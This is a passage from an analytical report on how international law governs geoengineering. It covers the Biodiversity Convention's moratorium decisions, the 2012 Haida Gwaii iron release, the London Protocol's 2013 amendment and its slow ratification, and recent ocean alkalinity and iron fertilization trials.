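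The HOME Alliance (2026), an international network opposed to geoengineering, has begun to build on this by citing the ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change, under which states taking climate action must consider their obligations under other environmental treaties. The opinion strengthens the case for applying Article 14 to geoengineering. It gives less support to paragraph 8(w), which is not an obligation and so falls outside the ICJ's reasoning.

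Governments' behavior is probably better evidence of the decision's status than its wording. In 2012 the conference invited Parties to report what they had done to carry out paragraph 8(w). The secretariat sent notices in November 2013 and February 2015, but only five Parties responded: Bolivia, Canada, Estonia, France and the United Kingdom. Germany did not respond, although its own agency thinks highly of the decision. Countries with no geoengineering projects may have had nothing to report, and governments neglect many such invitations. But if governments had regarded the decision as law, more of them would presumably have wanted to show that they were complying.

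### What each reaffirmation added

The Parties have returned to paragraph 8(w) several times and have never withdrawn it.

| Decision | Conference | What the Parties did | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| X/33 | Nagoya, October 2010 | Invited governments to consider ensuring that no geoengineering takes place | The restraint itself |
| XI/20 | Hyderabad, October 2012 | Reaffirmed it | Findings on the science and on gaps in the law; a request for reports |
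| XIII/14 | Cancún, December 2016 | Reaffirmed it | A call for more research on impacts and regulation |
| 16/22 | Cali, November 2024 | Reaffirmed it and urged Parties to ensure its implementation | Stronger language; a wider request for reports |

Decision XI/20, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related geoengineering*, gave the fullest explanation for the restraint. The Parties noted a finding that no single method met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability. They also noted that general legal principles, such as precaution and the duty to assess environmental effects, would be an incomplete basis for regulating geoengineering worldwide. They thought global controls might be most necessary for activities with serious effects across borders and those in the atmosphere or on the high seas, but had "no common understanding" of which organisation should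 run them. In effect, they acknowledged that one of their own conditions was far from being met and that nobody was responsible for meeting it.

The 2016 decision began as a draft by the convention's scientific advisers. Its first line, which reaffirms paragraph 8(w), is the same in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *SBSTTA-19 Recommendations* and in the text adopted in Cancún, as published on InforMEA, a UN website on environmental treaties. ETC Group welcomed the decision because some supporters were presenting geoengineering as a way to meet the 1.5°C goal of the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty adopted a year earlier.

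In 2016 the Parties also noted that "more transdisciplinary research and sharing of knowledge" was needed to understand how geoengineering would affect biodiversity and society. This does not widen the exception for experiments, since much of that research could be done without experimenting outdoors. But someone seeking permission for a field trial could cite it as evidence that the Parties wanted to learn more.

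By 2024 private companies had begun to act in spite of the decision, and governments meeting in Cali were more worried. Pacific island states led the push for a new reaffirmation, according to the HOME Alliance's *A Big Win As UN Convention on Biological Diversity COP16 Reaffirms Geoengineering* (2024). In decision 16/22 the Convention on Biological Diversity conference reaffirmed all its earlier decisions on geoengineering and urged Parties, and encouraged other governments, "to ensure their implementation". This was the strongest language it had used for geoengineering as a whole. ETC Group's claim that the Parties were urging themselves had been an exaggeration in 2010 but was now accurate. However, the text they urged one another to implement was still worded as an invitation to consider guidance.

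Saudi Arabia weakened the package in the final plenary. Fiji and other Pacific states had proposed a paragraph recording that geoengineering "could result in serious and irreversible impacts on biodiversity" and expressing deep concern about the growth of uncontrolled field experiments. According to ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024), every government in the negotiating group had accepted the paragraph, but Saudi Arabia objected in the plenary and the conference deleted it. ETC Group attributes the objection to the country's interest in selling oil and in technologies that might excuse continued emissions. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from an opponent.

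Saudi Arabia could also have blocked the reaffirmation, but it would have gained little, because the 2010 decision has no expiry date and would have stayed in place anyway. The deleted paragraph was new, so one objection was enough to keep it out.

The Cali conference also reaffirmed decision X/33 in a separate decision on marine life, in a passage about coral bleaching. ETC Group takes this as a warning against brightening clouds to shade coral reefs. The conference adopted decision 16/22 before it ran so far over time that too few delegates remained to take decisions.

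### Yerevan and the meaning of precaution

COP17 met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026 and adopted nearly 50 decisions. Its agenda again included biodiversity and climate change, the subject under which the Parties had reaffirmed the restraint two years earlier. The Convention on Biological Diversity's official closing release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), does not mention geoengineering, so it does not show whether the Parties repeated paragraph 8(w), added to it or left it alone.

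The Parties are very unlikely to have repealed the moratorium, because that would have needed the consent of the Pacific states that had fought for stronger wording in Cali. On 8 November, eight days after the conference closed, the HOME Alliance also called on governments to uphold the "repeatedly reaffirmed" moratorium. It would hardly have used those words if the Parties had just lifted it.

The argument in late 2026 was more about how much research the restraint should allow than about whether it still stood. In May a working paper from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) found that solar geoengineering was not currently a viable response to climate change, but presented continued research under globally coordinated oversight as prudent. In November a group of legal, social and natural scientists led by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a professor of sustainability law, attacked this position.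 According to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026), the group thinks international law calls for no development, outdoor experiments or deployment.

They mainly argue that precaution ordinarily halts an activity until evidence shows its risks are acceptable, but that nobody can safely collect such evidence for solar geoengineering. Only full-scale use, not a small test, could show how cooling the planet would affect rainfall or ecosystems, and by then people would already be living with the results. If they are right, the scientific basis that paragraph 8(w) requires can never exist, so the temporary ban the Parties adopted is in effect permanent.

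The argument is persuasive about regional rainfall but much less so about other questions. A small release could show how quickly particles clump together or how they react with ozone. Large volcanic eruptions, such as Pinatubo's in the Philippines in 1991, have also provided some evidence at full scale by cooling the planet for a year or two. But an eruption is an imperfect substitute for decades of continuous spraying, so much uncertainty would remain however much research governments funded.

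Precaution can also be used to argue against the group's conclusion. The preamble to the biodiversity convention says that scientific uncertainty should not be a reason to postpone measures against a serious threat to biodiversity. Climate change is such a threat, and supporters of geoengineering can argue that it is one of those measures. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues reply that geoengineering would mask warming without addressing its cause, make it easier to go on emitting, and expose later generations to a sharp rebound in warming if it stopped abruptly.

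The group goes further than the Parties did on outdoor experiments. Paragraph 8(w) explicitly allows small studies in a controlled setting, and the Parties have reaffirmed that exception each time they reaffirmed the restraint. UNEP and its critics agree that nobody should deploy solar geoengineering now. A government could agree with them and still license a balloon test if it judged the test small and the setting controlled.

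## The Haida Gwaii iron release and the London Protocol amendment, 2010 to 2026

In October 2010, two weeks before the Nagoya conference adopted its text on geoengineering, the Parties to the London treaties agreed Resolution LC-LP.2. It set out a framework for assessing whether a project was "legitimate scientific research", which they had exempted from their 2008 halt on ocean fertilization. Less than two years later, a company spread at least 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific without going through that assessment.

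### How a government assesses an experiment

Suppose a Canadian oceanographer wants to release five tonnes of iron sulphate in the Gulf of Alaska to find out how much of the resulting plankton bloom sinks. The proposal goes to the Canadian government, not to an international body. An official first checks whether the project counts as ocean fertilization, meaning that its main purpose is to make plankton grow, as it clearly is here.

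The official then checks whether the project is scientific research. The oceanographer must state a hypothesis, describe the method, site, timing and scale, and explain why other methods could not answer the question. Other scientists must review the proposal. The oceanographer must promise to publish the results and release the data by a set date. Economic interests must not influence the work, and nobody may profit directly from it, although the ship's owner can charge for the voyage.

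If the proposal passes, an environmental assessment follows. The oceanographer has to describe the site, estimate where currents will take the iron and the bloom, and work out what they could harm. The plan must include monitoring and a way to respond if something goes wrong. Canada should also consult other countries that the bloom might affect, in this case the United States. Canada can treat the experiment as legitimate research and let it go ahead only after both stages are complete.

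The framework sets no minimum size for a release, so even a few kilograms needs an assessment, though a simpler one. This avoids the problem of 2007, when the Parties warned against "large-scale" operations without defining the term.

The main weakness is that one government makes the decision. Neighbouring countries can object, but they have no veto. If several governments could license the same project, its backers could apply to the most lenient one, and the unilateralist's curse would apply to regulators instead of scientists. The framework reduces this risk but does not remove it, because all the governments are supposed to ask the same questions and outside reviewers have to assess the proposal.

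Some oceanographers had the opposite worry, that the framework would stifle research. Scientists ran no open-ocean iron experiment in the ten years after LOHAFEX, the German-Indian expedition of 2009. South Korean researchers designed one for the Southern Ocean but did not carry it out. Paperwork and controversy probably discouraged some teams, but LOHAFEX had also shown that a bloom may store almost no carbon, which made another expensive voyage harder to justify.

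### A village, a loan and a theory about salmon

Old Massett is a Haida village of several hundred people on Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off the coast of British Columbia. Salmon are central to its diet and economy, and catches had been poor. In August 2008 Kasatochi, a volcano in the Aleutian Islands, scattered iron-bearing ash across the Gulf of Alaska, and a huge plankton bloom followed. Two years later about 30 million sockeye salmon returned to the Fraser River, the largest run in almost a century. Some oceanographers suggested that the bloom had fed these salmon when they were young, but others doubted that the fish had been in the right place at the right time to benefit.

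Russ George, whose company Planktos had given up its fertilization plans in 2008, proposed that the village imitate the volcano. The Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation would spread iron in the ocean where young salmon feed. The village would get more fish, and the corporation would sell credits for the carbon the plankton took up. In 2011 the residents voted to lend the corporation about C$2.5 million. John Disney, the village's economic development officer, became its president, and George became its chief scientist.

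In July 2012 a chartered fishing boat, the Ocean Pearl, carried the iron to an eddy about 200 nautical miles west of the islands, near the outer limit of the waters where Canada controls fishing and other resources. Marine Link's *Sea Fertilization Objection by IMO Convention Signatories* (2012) gives the amount as 100 tonnes of iron sulphate. Other accounts give 120 tonnes because they include 20 tonnes of iron oxide, which dissolves poorly in seawater. The sulphate is about one-fifth iron by weight, so the crew released roughly 20 tonnes of readily soluble iron, about five times as much as LOHAFEX had.

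The credits could not have repaid the village on any reasonable estimate. At the average rate from the Southern Ocean experiments, 20 tonnes of iron would have stored the equivalent of about 14,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. To cover the loan, the corporation would have had to sell credits for about C$180 a tonne, when voluntary buyers typically paid less than C$10. The credits would also have needed certification, which no recognised scheme offered for ocean fertilization.

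The effect on salmon is harder to judge. Satellites recorded an unusually strong bloom in the area in August 2012. In 2013 Alaska's fishermen caught a record number of pink salmon, which had gone to sea in the spring of 2012, and the project's supporters partly credited the iron. But pink salmon in the region often have strong runs in odd-numbered years, and many of those fish came from stocks that may never have encountered the bloom. With only one fertilized eddy, researchers cannot separate the effect of the iron from that of a naturally good year. Reviewers would probably have raised this problem if they had been consulted before the ship sailed.

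### From a warning to a search warrant

In May 2012, about two months before the Ocean Pearl sailed, staff of Canada's environment department, Environment Canada, warned the corporation that ocean fertilization was not allowed without the government's approval. The government therefore knew enough to act and had legal power over the Canadian boat, but took no publicly reported step to keep it in port.

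The public found out on 15 October, when the Guardian reported the release, which ETC Group had helped to uncover. The timing was awkward for Canada, because the Parties to the biodiversity convention were meeting in Hyderabad that week to discuss geoengineering. Peter Kent, the Canadian environment minister, called the project "rogue science" and said that enforcement officers were already investigating.

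The Council of the Haida Nation, which represents all Haida people, also distanced itself from the release. Old Massett's vote was democratic, but it involved only one village, and the bloom spread over thousands of square kilometres of sea that other Haida, other Canadians and Alaskans also fish. The villagers who voted had a lot to gain if the iron worked and would have suffered only part of any harm it did.

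The London Parties held their annual meeting two weeks after the news broke. They expressed "grave concern" and, as Marine Link reported, stated that legitimate research means proposals assessed and found acceptable under the 2010 framework. This made the 2008 rule more definite, so an operator could no longer plausibly call a project legitimate research just because it had a hypothesis and some instruments. The Parties also noted Canada's investigation with approval. They imposed no penalty, because neither treaty gives the meeting power over a private company.

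Canadian officers executed search warrants in March 2013, including at the corporation's Vancouver office, and the corporation challenged the warrants in court. The corporation dismissed George in May. No charges from the investigation were publicly reported.

The corporation had hoped to fertilize again but did not. Its money was largely gone, its chief promoter had left, and it was under criminal investigation, and it is difficult to say which mattered most. Some of the people involved moved to a new Canadian venture, Oceaneos, which in 2017 was seeking Chile's permission to release up to 10 tonnes of iron off the Chilean coast. Oceaneos presented the plan as fisheries research and said it would not sell carbon credits from it. Oceanographers in Chile objected, and the release did not take place as planned. Unlike the corporation, Oceaneos had asked for a permit, and its proposed release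 was much smaller. This suggests that the scandal had some effect even without a conviction, although one successor is weak evidence.

### The case for the defence

George told the Guardian that the international moratoria were a "mythology" and did not apply to the project. The corporation said that it had broken no law, that the voyage was scientific research, and that federal agencies had known about it and helped. It had collected a lot of data from drifting buoys, underwater gliders and water samples. The US ocean agency, NOAA, had lent some of the buoys but said the project had not told it about the iron.

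The claim that officials knew about the project is a weak defense, because knowing about a plan is different from approving it, and the officials who knew most had warned against it. The claim about research is stronger, and the 2010 framework gives a fair way to test it.

| Requirement in the 2010 framework | The Haida project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The main purpose is to make plankton grow | Iron to grow plankton for salmon | Yes, so the framework applies |
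| A scientific question and a suitable method | A real hypothesis, but one eddy could not show an effect on salmon | Doubtful |
| Peer review of the proposal | No published review before the release | Failed |
| No direct economic gain | Carbon credits to repay the village's loan | Failed |
| A plan to publish | Much data collected, some later made available | Partly met |
| Environmental assessment | None that the government had accepted | Failed |
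| Government approval | A warning in May not to proceed | Failed |

The corporation could have corrected most of these failures by applying a year earlier and waiting, but correcting the financial one would have meant giving up the carbon credits it had promised to use to repay the loan. The corporation was therefore wrong to describe the release as legitimate research in the sense the Parties had agreed.

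The corporation's legal argument was better. Canadian law on dumping at sea makes the same exception for placement as the London treaties, and the corporation had plainly not been trying to get rid of iron. To win a conviction, prosecutors would have had to persuade the court that feeding plankton was contrary to the treaties' aims, and their best evidence would have been the non-binding resolutions of 2008 and 2010. Courts are reluctant to punish people for breaking a rule that was unclear at the time. These legal difficulties may be why no charges followed, although the government could also have had trouble with evidence or lost interest.

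### What the Parties adopted in 2013

A binding rule would have removed that uncertainty. The Parties had been considering one since at least 2009, before the Haida release gave them a recent example of a company ignoring their resolutions. In 2013 Australia, Nigeria and South Korea proposed an amendment to the London Protocol, and the Parties adopted it on 18 October as resolution LP.4(8). The text is in the Centre for International Law's *2013 Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* (2013).

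The amendment defines marine geoengineering as "a deliberate intervention in the marine environment to manipulate natural processes" that has the potential to cause harmful effects, "especially" if these may be widespread, long-lasting or severe. Farm fertilizer that washes down a river and causes a bloom is not covered, because nobody intended the bloom. Countering climate change is only one example of a qualifying purpose, so the definition can still cover a company that says its aim is to increase fish stocks.

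The prohibition is in a new article, 6bis, not in the broad definition. The article forbids Parties to allow anyone to place matter in the sea from ships, aircraft, platforms or other structures at sea for any activity listed in a new Annex 4, unless the list provides for a permit. The annex lists only ocean fertilization and prohibits all of it except legitimate scientific research, which a government may consider for a permit.

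As worded, Article 6bis restricts only the activities that Annex 4 names, and Columbia Law School reads it the same way. IMO, which hosts the London meetings, describes Annex 4 as a positive list of permitted methods and says the amendment prohibits all other marine geoengineering, but the wording does not support this. Adding lime to the sea to help it absorb carbon dioxide might count as marine geoengineering under the amendment's definition, but it would not need a permit under Article 6bis. The older rules on dumping would still apply, as would the argument that placing lime for a purpose is not dumping.

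For ocean fertilization, though, the amendment reverses the default. Without it, a company can claim that its iron is lawful placement until someone shows otherwise. Under the amendment, a project is unlawful unless a government has assessed it as research and issued a permit. Opponents no longer have to prove that the project would do harm, and no one has to decide whether the iron is waste. Article 6bis expressly exempts activities listed in Annex 4, which have their own rules, from the Protocol's general ban on dumping.

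The preamble of LP.4(8) also shows how one meeting can strengthen another's wording when citing it. It recalls that the biodiversity convention had "invited Parties to ensure" that no climate-related geoengineering takes place without effective controls. The Nagoya decision had only invited governments to consider guidance to that effect, but the London Parties left out "consider".

### How the permit would work

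Annex 5 sets out how a government should assess any activity on the list. The 2010 framework stays in use for ocean fertilization, and a government that meets its terms is deemed to comply with Annex 5. Annex 5 repeats the framework's conditions on peer review, publication and economic gain almost word for word. The important change is that a Party bound by the amendment would have to put the assessment into its own law or administrative rules, and could issue a permit only if the assessment showed that the activity was not contrary to the Protocol's aims.

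Applicants must describe what they will put in the sea, where it comes from, how toxic it is and how long it lasts. If the description is too poor for a proper assessment, the government must refuse the permit. Applicants must also show before starting that they have enough money to finish the work, including any monitoring the permit requires. This is a sensible precaution against projects running out of money, as happened to Planktos, a company whose ship was stuck in Madeira waiting for funds.

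The assessment ends with what Annex 5 calls an impact hypothesis, a short statement of the effects the government expects in the area and beyond it, including in other countries' waters. Scientists measure conditions before the release, then monitor both the site and comparable untouched sites afterwards. If the hypothesis is wrong, the government may have to stop the project.

Annex 5 could make research very difficult because it bars a government from considering an activity further if there is not enough information to determine its likely effects. Scientists often run an experiment because they do not know what will happen, and Annex 5 elsewhere accepts that research may be needed to understand a technique's effects. The two provisions are compatible if the government has to predict only the effects of the experiment itself. Oceanographers can predict fairly well what five tonnes of iron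 sulphate would do to a patch of the Gulf of Alaska, because they have done similar experiments before. On that reading, a permit of this size would not require them to predict what fertilizing the whole gulf every year would do to fisheries, which they cannot do.

The annex contains more provisions on other countries than the original Protocol did. A government must set up a consultation process before it decides, and affected countries should receive notice. The government should seek consent from all countries "with jurisdiction or interests in the region of potential impact" and consider advice from independent international experts, but it does not have to obtain the consent or follow the advice. The decision therefore still rests with one government, as it did in 2010. Requiring every affected country to agree would have guarded better against an overoptimistic regulator, but it would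 also have let a single neighbour block harmless research.

### How the list could grow

Once the amendment is in force, the Parties could add other techniques fairly quickly, because the Protocol treats its annexes as technical and makes them easier to change than its articles. A two-thirds majority of the Parties present and voting can adopt a change to an annex. The change takes effect after 100 days for every Party except those that declare in time that they cannot accept it. The 2022 change on sewage sludge followed this procedure.

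If 40 Parties wanted to restrict the spreading of crushed rock at sea and three did not, the 40 could add it to Annex 4, and the three could exempt themselves. The exemption would matter if one of the three had the companies and ships involved. But silence would count as acceptance of the addition, so a government with no strong view would end up bound, whereas a government that does nothing is not bound by the amendment itself.

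### The Haida project under the amendment

If the amendment had bound Canada in 2012, the corporation would have had much less to argue about, because its boat placed matter in the sea to stimulate plankton. It could have replied that its principal intention was to restore salmon, but that reply is weak, because the iron was supposed to help the salmon by growing plankton. Annex 4 excludes "conventional aquaculture or mariculture", but spreading iron over an open-ocean eddy is hard to describe as conventional fish farming.

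The corporation would then have needed a permit, available only for legitimate research. The planned carbon credits would have been a serious obstacle on their own. The corporation would also have had to show that it could pay for years of monitoring, and Canada would have had to consult the United States before deciding.

The amendment would not have physically prevented the voyage. The corporation did not apply for approval in 2012, and a company willing to ignore a warning in May might also have ignored a permit requirement. But the amendment would have obliged Canada not to allow the release, so officials who knew about it two months ahead would have had a stronger reason to detain the boat or go to court. And if Canada had written the rule into its own law, as the amendment requires, prosecutors would have had to prove only that the crew had spread the iron to fertilize the sea without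 a permit.

### Nine acceptances of 37

The amendment is still not in force. It needs acceptance by two thirds of the Protocol's Parties, and even then it will bind only those that have accepted it. The United Kingdom accepted it in 2016, almost three years after the Parties adopted the text, and was the first to do so, according to Maritime Professional's *UK First to Accept Marine Geoengineering Amendments*. By January 2025, six Parties had accepted it: Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom.

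Australia, Croatia and Denmark joined them during 2025. *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (Dixon, 2025), an account by an observer from the carbon storage programme IEAGHG, lists nine acceptances, the same nine as IMO. The amendment needed 37 to take effect, so it was still 28 short. If governments continued to accept it at the 2025 rate of three a year, it would take effect in about 2035.

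Eight of the nine states that have accepted the amendment are European. Australia took nearly twelve years to accept it, despite having proposed it with Nigeria and South Korea. Those two co-sponsors have not accepted it, and Canada, where it would have made the most difference in 2012, has not either. The United States cannot accept it without first joining the Protocol.

The threshold also rises with membership, because two thirds of all Parties to the Protocol must accept the amendment. With 56 Parties instead of 55, it is 38 instead of 37. Each new member that does not accept the amendment makes it slightly harder to bring into force. In 2025 the Parties drew up a work plan to increase ratifications of both the Protocol and the amendment, according to IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*. These two goals conflict slightly unless new members accept both texts together.

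Governments seem to have delayed ratification more because they had little reason to hurry than because they opposed restricting ocean fertilization. A government that wants to ban fertilization from its own ships can pass a law without waiting for 36 others, and gains little at home by ratifying as well. Ratification also takes parliamentary time, and after 2012 no company was openly preparing a release on the scale of the Haida one. The resolutions of 2008 and 2010 may also have reduced the urgency. When the Parties adopted the amendment, they reaffirmed that both resolutions would apply to everyone until it took effect, so a ministry could reasonably conclude that the subject was already covered.

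The Protocol's other stalled amendment, on exporting carbon dioxide, supports this explanation. It is four years older and has industry support, but Dixon reports that it had only 15 acceptances by November 2025. Twelve countries had declared that they would apply it provisionally, which allowed exports to begin and left those countries with less reason to press the others to accept it. Governments appear slow to ratify these amendments, whether the amendments loosen rules or tighten them.

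The general law of treaties bars the nine states that have accepted the amendment from defeating its purpose before it takes effect. But this duty ends if the delay becomes unduly long, and after more than a decade a government could argue that it has lapsed.

### Amending an amendment

The 2013 amendment is still not in force, and it covers a shrinking share of the field because companies and researchers have turned to other ways of making the sea absorb carbon, none of which is in Annex 4. At their 2024 meeting, the Parties discussed adding some of these techniques at once, replacing the 2013 text with a longer one, or adopting a resolution on how the existing treaties apply.

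All three have drawbacks. The United Kingdom argued that amending a text not yet in force would cause confusion and might discourage further ratifications, according to Columbia Law School. Finland pointed out that a replacement would require countries that had accepted the 2013 version to revise their approvals. The Netherlands saw no difficulty in amending the text. The British and Finnish concerns are probably justified in the short term, since a government that expects a different text next year has a good excuse to wait. But leaving the text alone could also discourage ratification, because a government may hesitate to spend parliamentary time on an amendment that covers only ocean fertilization.

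A resolution would be faster than an amendment because it needs no ratification, but the United States could obstruct it more easily. The United States has no vote on amending the Protocol, whereas a resolution under both treaties would normally need its consent or at least its silence. In 2024 it opposed adopting a resolution at that stage and said that any resolution should leave room for later decisions to allow deployment as well as research. The United Kingdom also thought a resolution premature, while Germany and the Netherlands were in favour. The meeting adopted neither a resolution nor an amendment.

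In 2025 the Parties made slight progress. According to their IMO statement, they asked a working group to try to draft a resolution on how the two treaties apply to marine geoengineering, taking the 2013 amendment into account "as appropriate". The group was also to identify options for listing new techniques and work out how governments should apply a revised version of the 2010 framework. Dixon notes that marine geoengineering took up more of the meeting than any other subject.

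The group also had to agree on how to interpret the rule on economic gain, which the Parties had first written fifteen years earlier. The rule seems clear for the Haida corporation, which planned to sell credits for the carbon its release had stored. It is less clear for a company that sells no credits from its trial but whose investors are funding it because they expect to sell credits later. Annex 5 forbids gain "arising directly from the experiment or the outcomes" but allows future income from patented technology. A strict reading would exclude most private research, but a lenient one would let a company call its first years of business an experiment. Columbia Law School quotes an American research strategy of November 2024 that supported private funding for this kind of work, including advance commitments to buy credits, while Germany told the Parties that commercial deployment was not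 yet justifiable.

The group was due to report to the Parties' next annual meeting, in October 2026. That meeting could adopt a resolution or agree on how to interpret the rule about money, but it could not bring the amendment into force. That would have required at least 28 more governments to ratify within a year, about three times as many as had done so in the previous twelve years.

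## Companies and researchers at sea and in the air, 2021 to 2026

The London Protocol's 2013 amendment lists only ocean fertilization, but by the 2020s most companies working at sea had moved on to other techniques. Private firms have begun selling credits for marine carbon dioxide removal (making the ocean absorb and store more carbon dioxide), according to State of the Planet's *New Report* (2026), from the Columbia Climate School. In solar geoengineering, public institutions and nonprofits did most of the research until two start-ups, Make Sunsets and Stardust Solutions, entered the field, according to the journalist Naomi Mihara.

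### Alkaline seawater and sunken wood

Iron fertilization depends on living things, because algae have to grow, die and sink before other organisms eat them. Ocean alkalinity enhancement depends mainly on chemistry. Some of the carbon dioxide in seawater remains a dissolved gas, which can escape back into the air. If a ship adds an alkaline material, such as sodium hydroxide or certain kinds of ground rock, the gas turns into bicarbonate:

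CO₂ + OH⁻ → HCO₃⁻

Bicarbonate cannot escape into the air. The surface water now contains less dissolved carbon dioxide, so it absorbs more from the atmosphere. In theory the ocean could hold this carbon for thousands of years without any of it having to sink.

The treated water must stay near the surface until it has absorbed the extra carbon dioxide, which can take months, and currents may carry it down first. The ocean also absorbs so much carbon dioxide naturally that nobody can directly measure what a project added, so sellers of credits have to estimate it with models. The main local risks are a sudden rise in pH, which can harm plankton, and metals such as nickel that some rocks release.

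Biomass sinking means growing seaweed or other plants, or collecting waste wood on land, and sinking the material in deep water. The plants have already taken their carbon from the air, so a company can at least weigh what it sinks. But farmed seaweed takes nutrients that plankton would otherwise use, and a thick layer of rotting plants could use up the oxygen on the seabed.

Neither technique fits neatly under the London treaties. Sinking wood to leave it on the seabed looks much more like disposal than spreading iron does. But the Protocol's list of materials that may be dumped includes organic material of natural origin, so a government could license the wood as waste. Sodium hydroxide is not on the list, but a company could argue, as Planktos might have argued about its iron, that it was placing the material for a purpose other than disposal.

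A company can also avoid the question by working from land, because the treaties cover only ships, aircraft, platforms and other structures at sea. Since 2023 the Canadian company Planetary Technologies has added magnesium hydroxide to cooling water that a power station discharges into Halifax harbour, Nova Scotia. In 2025 a certification company issued Planetary the first verified credits for alkalinity enhancement, covering about 600 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

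Running Tide, an American company, worked at sea on a much larger scale. In 2023 it sank about 19,000 tonnes of wood chips, coated with alkaline dust, off Iceland. It sold carbon credits for the work to Microsoft and other companies. Iceland is a Party to the London Protocol, but its government accepted the project as research rather than dumping. Under the framework for ocean fertilization, the sale of credits would have been a strong reason to refuse it. No treaty body stopped Running Tide. It closed in June 2024 because, according to its founder, too few companies wanted to buy credits.

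### Four statements from London

The London Parties anticipated these projects and issued a statement each year from 2022 to 2025. In the first, the IMO reported, they selected four techniques for priority evaluation. Two would remove carbon, by adding alkalinity or by growing and sinking biomass. The Parties also began to consider solar geoengineering under their treaty on dumping, with the other two techniques, which would reflect sunlight by brightening clouds over the sea or by putting microbubbles or reflective material in the water.

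| Year | What the Parties stated | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Four techniques need priority evaluation, and none is a substitute for cutting emissions | Attention to techniques other than ocean fertilization |
| 2023 | All four could have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, so anything except legitimate scientific research should be deferred | A call for restraint |
| 2024 | The techniques need more legal and technical analysis | Mention of potential benefits as well as risks |
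| 2025 | Private and commercial projects could cause harm, and activities should be consistent with the treaties | Concern about private projects, and a plan to draft a resolution |

The 2023 statement came closest to a moratorium. It extended the exception for legitimate scientific research to the four new techniques, but it had less legal weight than the 2008 resolution on fertilization, in which the Parties agreed how to interpret their treaties. According to IMO, the Parties stated in 2023 only that the activities "should be deferred", so a government that disagreed could license a project without contradicting an agreed interpretation of the treaties.

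Germany and the United States still disagreed about commercial deployment, but the Parties found some common ground in 2024, when Germany asked for future discussions to cover benefits as well as risks. France and Greenpeace supported the request, according to Columbia Law School. At earlier meetings some Parties had argued for considering only the risks.

Some researchers thought even the preparatory work could harm their field. Just before the 2024 meeting, Ocean Visions, an American nonprofit that promotes ocean-based responses to climate change, urged governments to take no action on a draft that would have added techniques to Annex 4, the amendment's list. Its *Statement on Proposed Marine Geoengineering Resolution* (2024) warned of a "direct negative impact" on the growing field. The legal risk was small because the amendment was far from taking effect. But investors and permit officials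 might well have treated a listing as a sign of future restrictions, and the framework's rule against economic gain would have threatened any company that funded its trials by selling credits.

The 2025 statement added a concern about fairness. According to IMO, some Parties worried about effects on the least developed countries and small island states, which often lack the information and resources to judge a project near their waters. The Parties also planned to consider how their work relates to a newer treaty on marine life in the high seas.

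### A permit for the Gulf of Maine

The most complete example of a trial under national law is from the United States, which has not joined the Protocol. Scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution wanted to release sodium hydroxide into the ocean and track how it changed the water. They needed an EPA permit under the US ocean dumping law. They did not plan to sell credits.

In 2024 the EPA published a tentative approval and invited comments. At that point the scientists planned a small release south of Martha's Vineyard that summer, followed by one of up to 250,000 litres in the Gulf of Maine. Fishing groups and environmental campaigners objected. The team could not get a suitable ship in time, so it postponed the work and later proposed a single release about a quarter the size of the larger one. The EPA granted the permit in spring 2025.

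That August the crew released about 65,000 litres of a solution that was half sodium hydroxide by weight, with a red dye to make the patch visible. The pH of the water rose from about 7.95 to 8.3. In early results reported in February 2026, the team estimated that the patch had absorbed up to 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide within days. The team found no significant harm to plankton or to the larvae of fish and lobsters, but did not study adult fish or marine mammals.

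The solution contained about 50 tonnes of sodium hydroxide, enough to make the sea eventually absorb roughly 45 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about what three Americans emit in a year. Making sodium hydroxide takes a lot of electricity. If that electricity came from an ordinary grid, generating it may have emitted almost as much carbon dioxide as the sea will absorb. Those emissions hardly matter for an experiment, but they could wipe out the benefit a company claims to sell.

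The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, examined this problem in a September 2026 report. According to State of the Planet, their committee found that developers account for such emissions so inconsistently that methods are hard to compare. It also concluded that gaps in governance "directly constrain the near-term scalability" of alkalinity enhancement, and called for work on international, national and local rules. Committee member Romany Webb, who also wrote Columbia Law School's account of the London talks, warned that progress might "prove impossible" without clearer rules.

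Given the Woods Hole permit, this warning seems too strong for a single experiment in one country's waters. It is more convincing for a company that wants to treat large areas of the high seas for decades, because no international body can currently give such a company permission. A UN review, the World Ocean Assessment's *Geoengineering*, also calls the existing frameworks "limited and fragmented".

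Exploring Ocean Iron Solutions, a research group led by Ken Buesseler of Woods Hole, has proposed an iron fertilization trial covering up to 10,000 square kilometres of the north-east Pacific. Planktos planned to fertilize an area of the same size in 2007, while LOHAFEX covered about 300 square kilometres. The scientists want a large patch because currents quickly dilute a small one, which makes it hard to tell how much carbon sinks. The group has said it will seek permits and will not sell carbon credits.

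They first hoped to begin in 2026, but they had raised only a small part of the roughly $160 million that the full programme would cost. Algae grow little in the dark northern winter, so 2027 is now the earliest realistic date. Lack of money has delayed this trial more than any treaty has, although donors are probably cautious because of the subject's history.

Buesseler is also among the scientists who set out conditions for larger projects. In *Three challenges to marine carbon dioxide removal*, Brun, Lecerf and colleagues (2026) argue that gaps in knowledge, ecological and social risks, and inadequate governance must all be dealt with before anyone considers these methods a scalable climate solution. Scientists can hold this view and still want a trial, since some of the knowledge gaps can be filled only at sea.

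### Balloons in Sweden and Mexico

In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon from Kiruna, in Arctic Sweden, as the first step in an experiment called SCoPEx. They eventually wanted to release up to two kilograms of calcium carbonate about 20 kilometres up and measure how the particles spread and reflected light. The first flight would only have tested the equipment, without releasing any particles.

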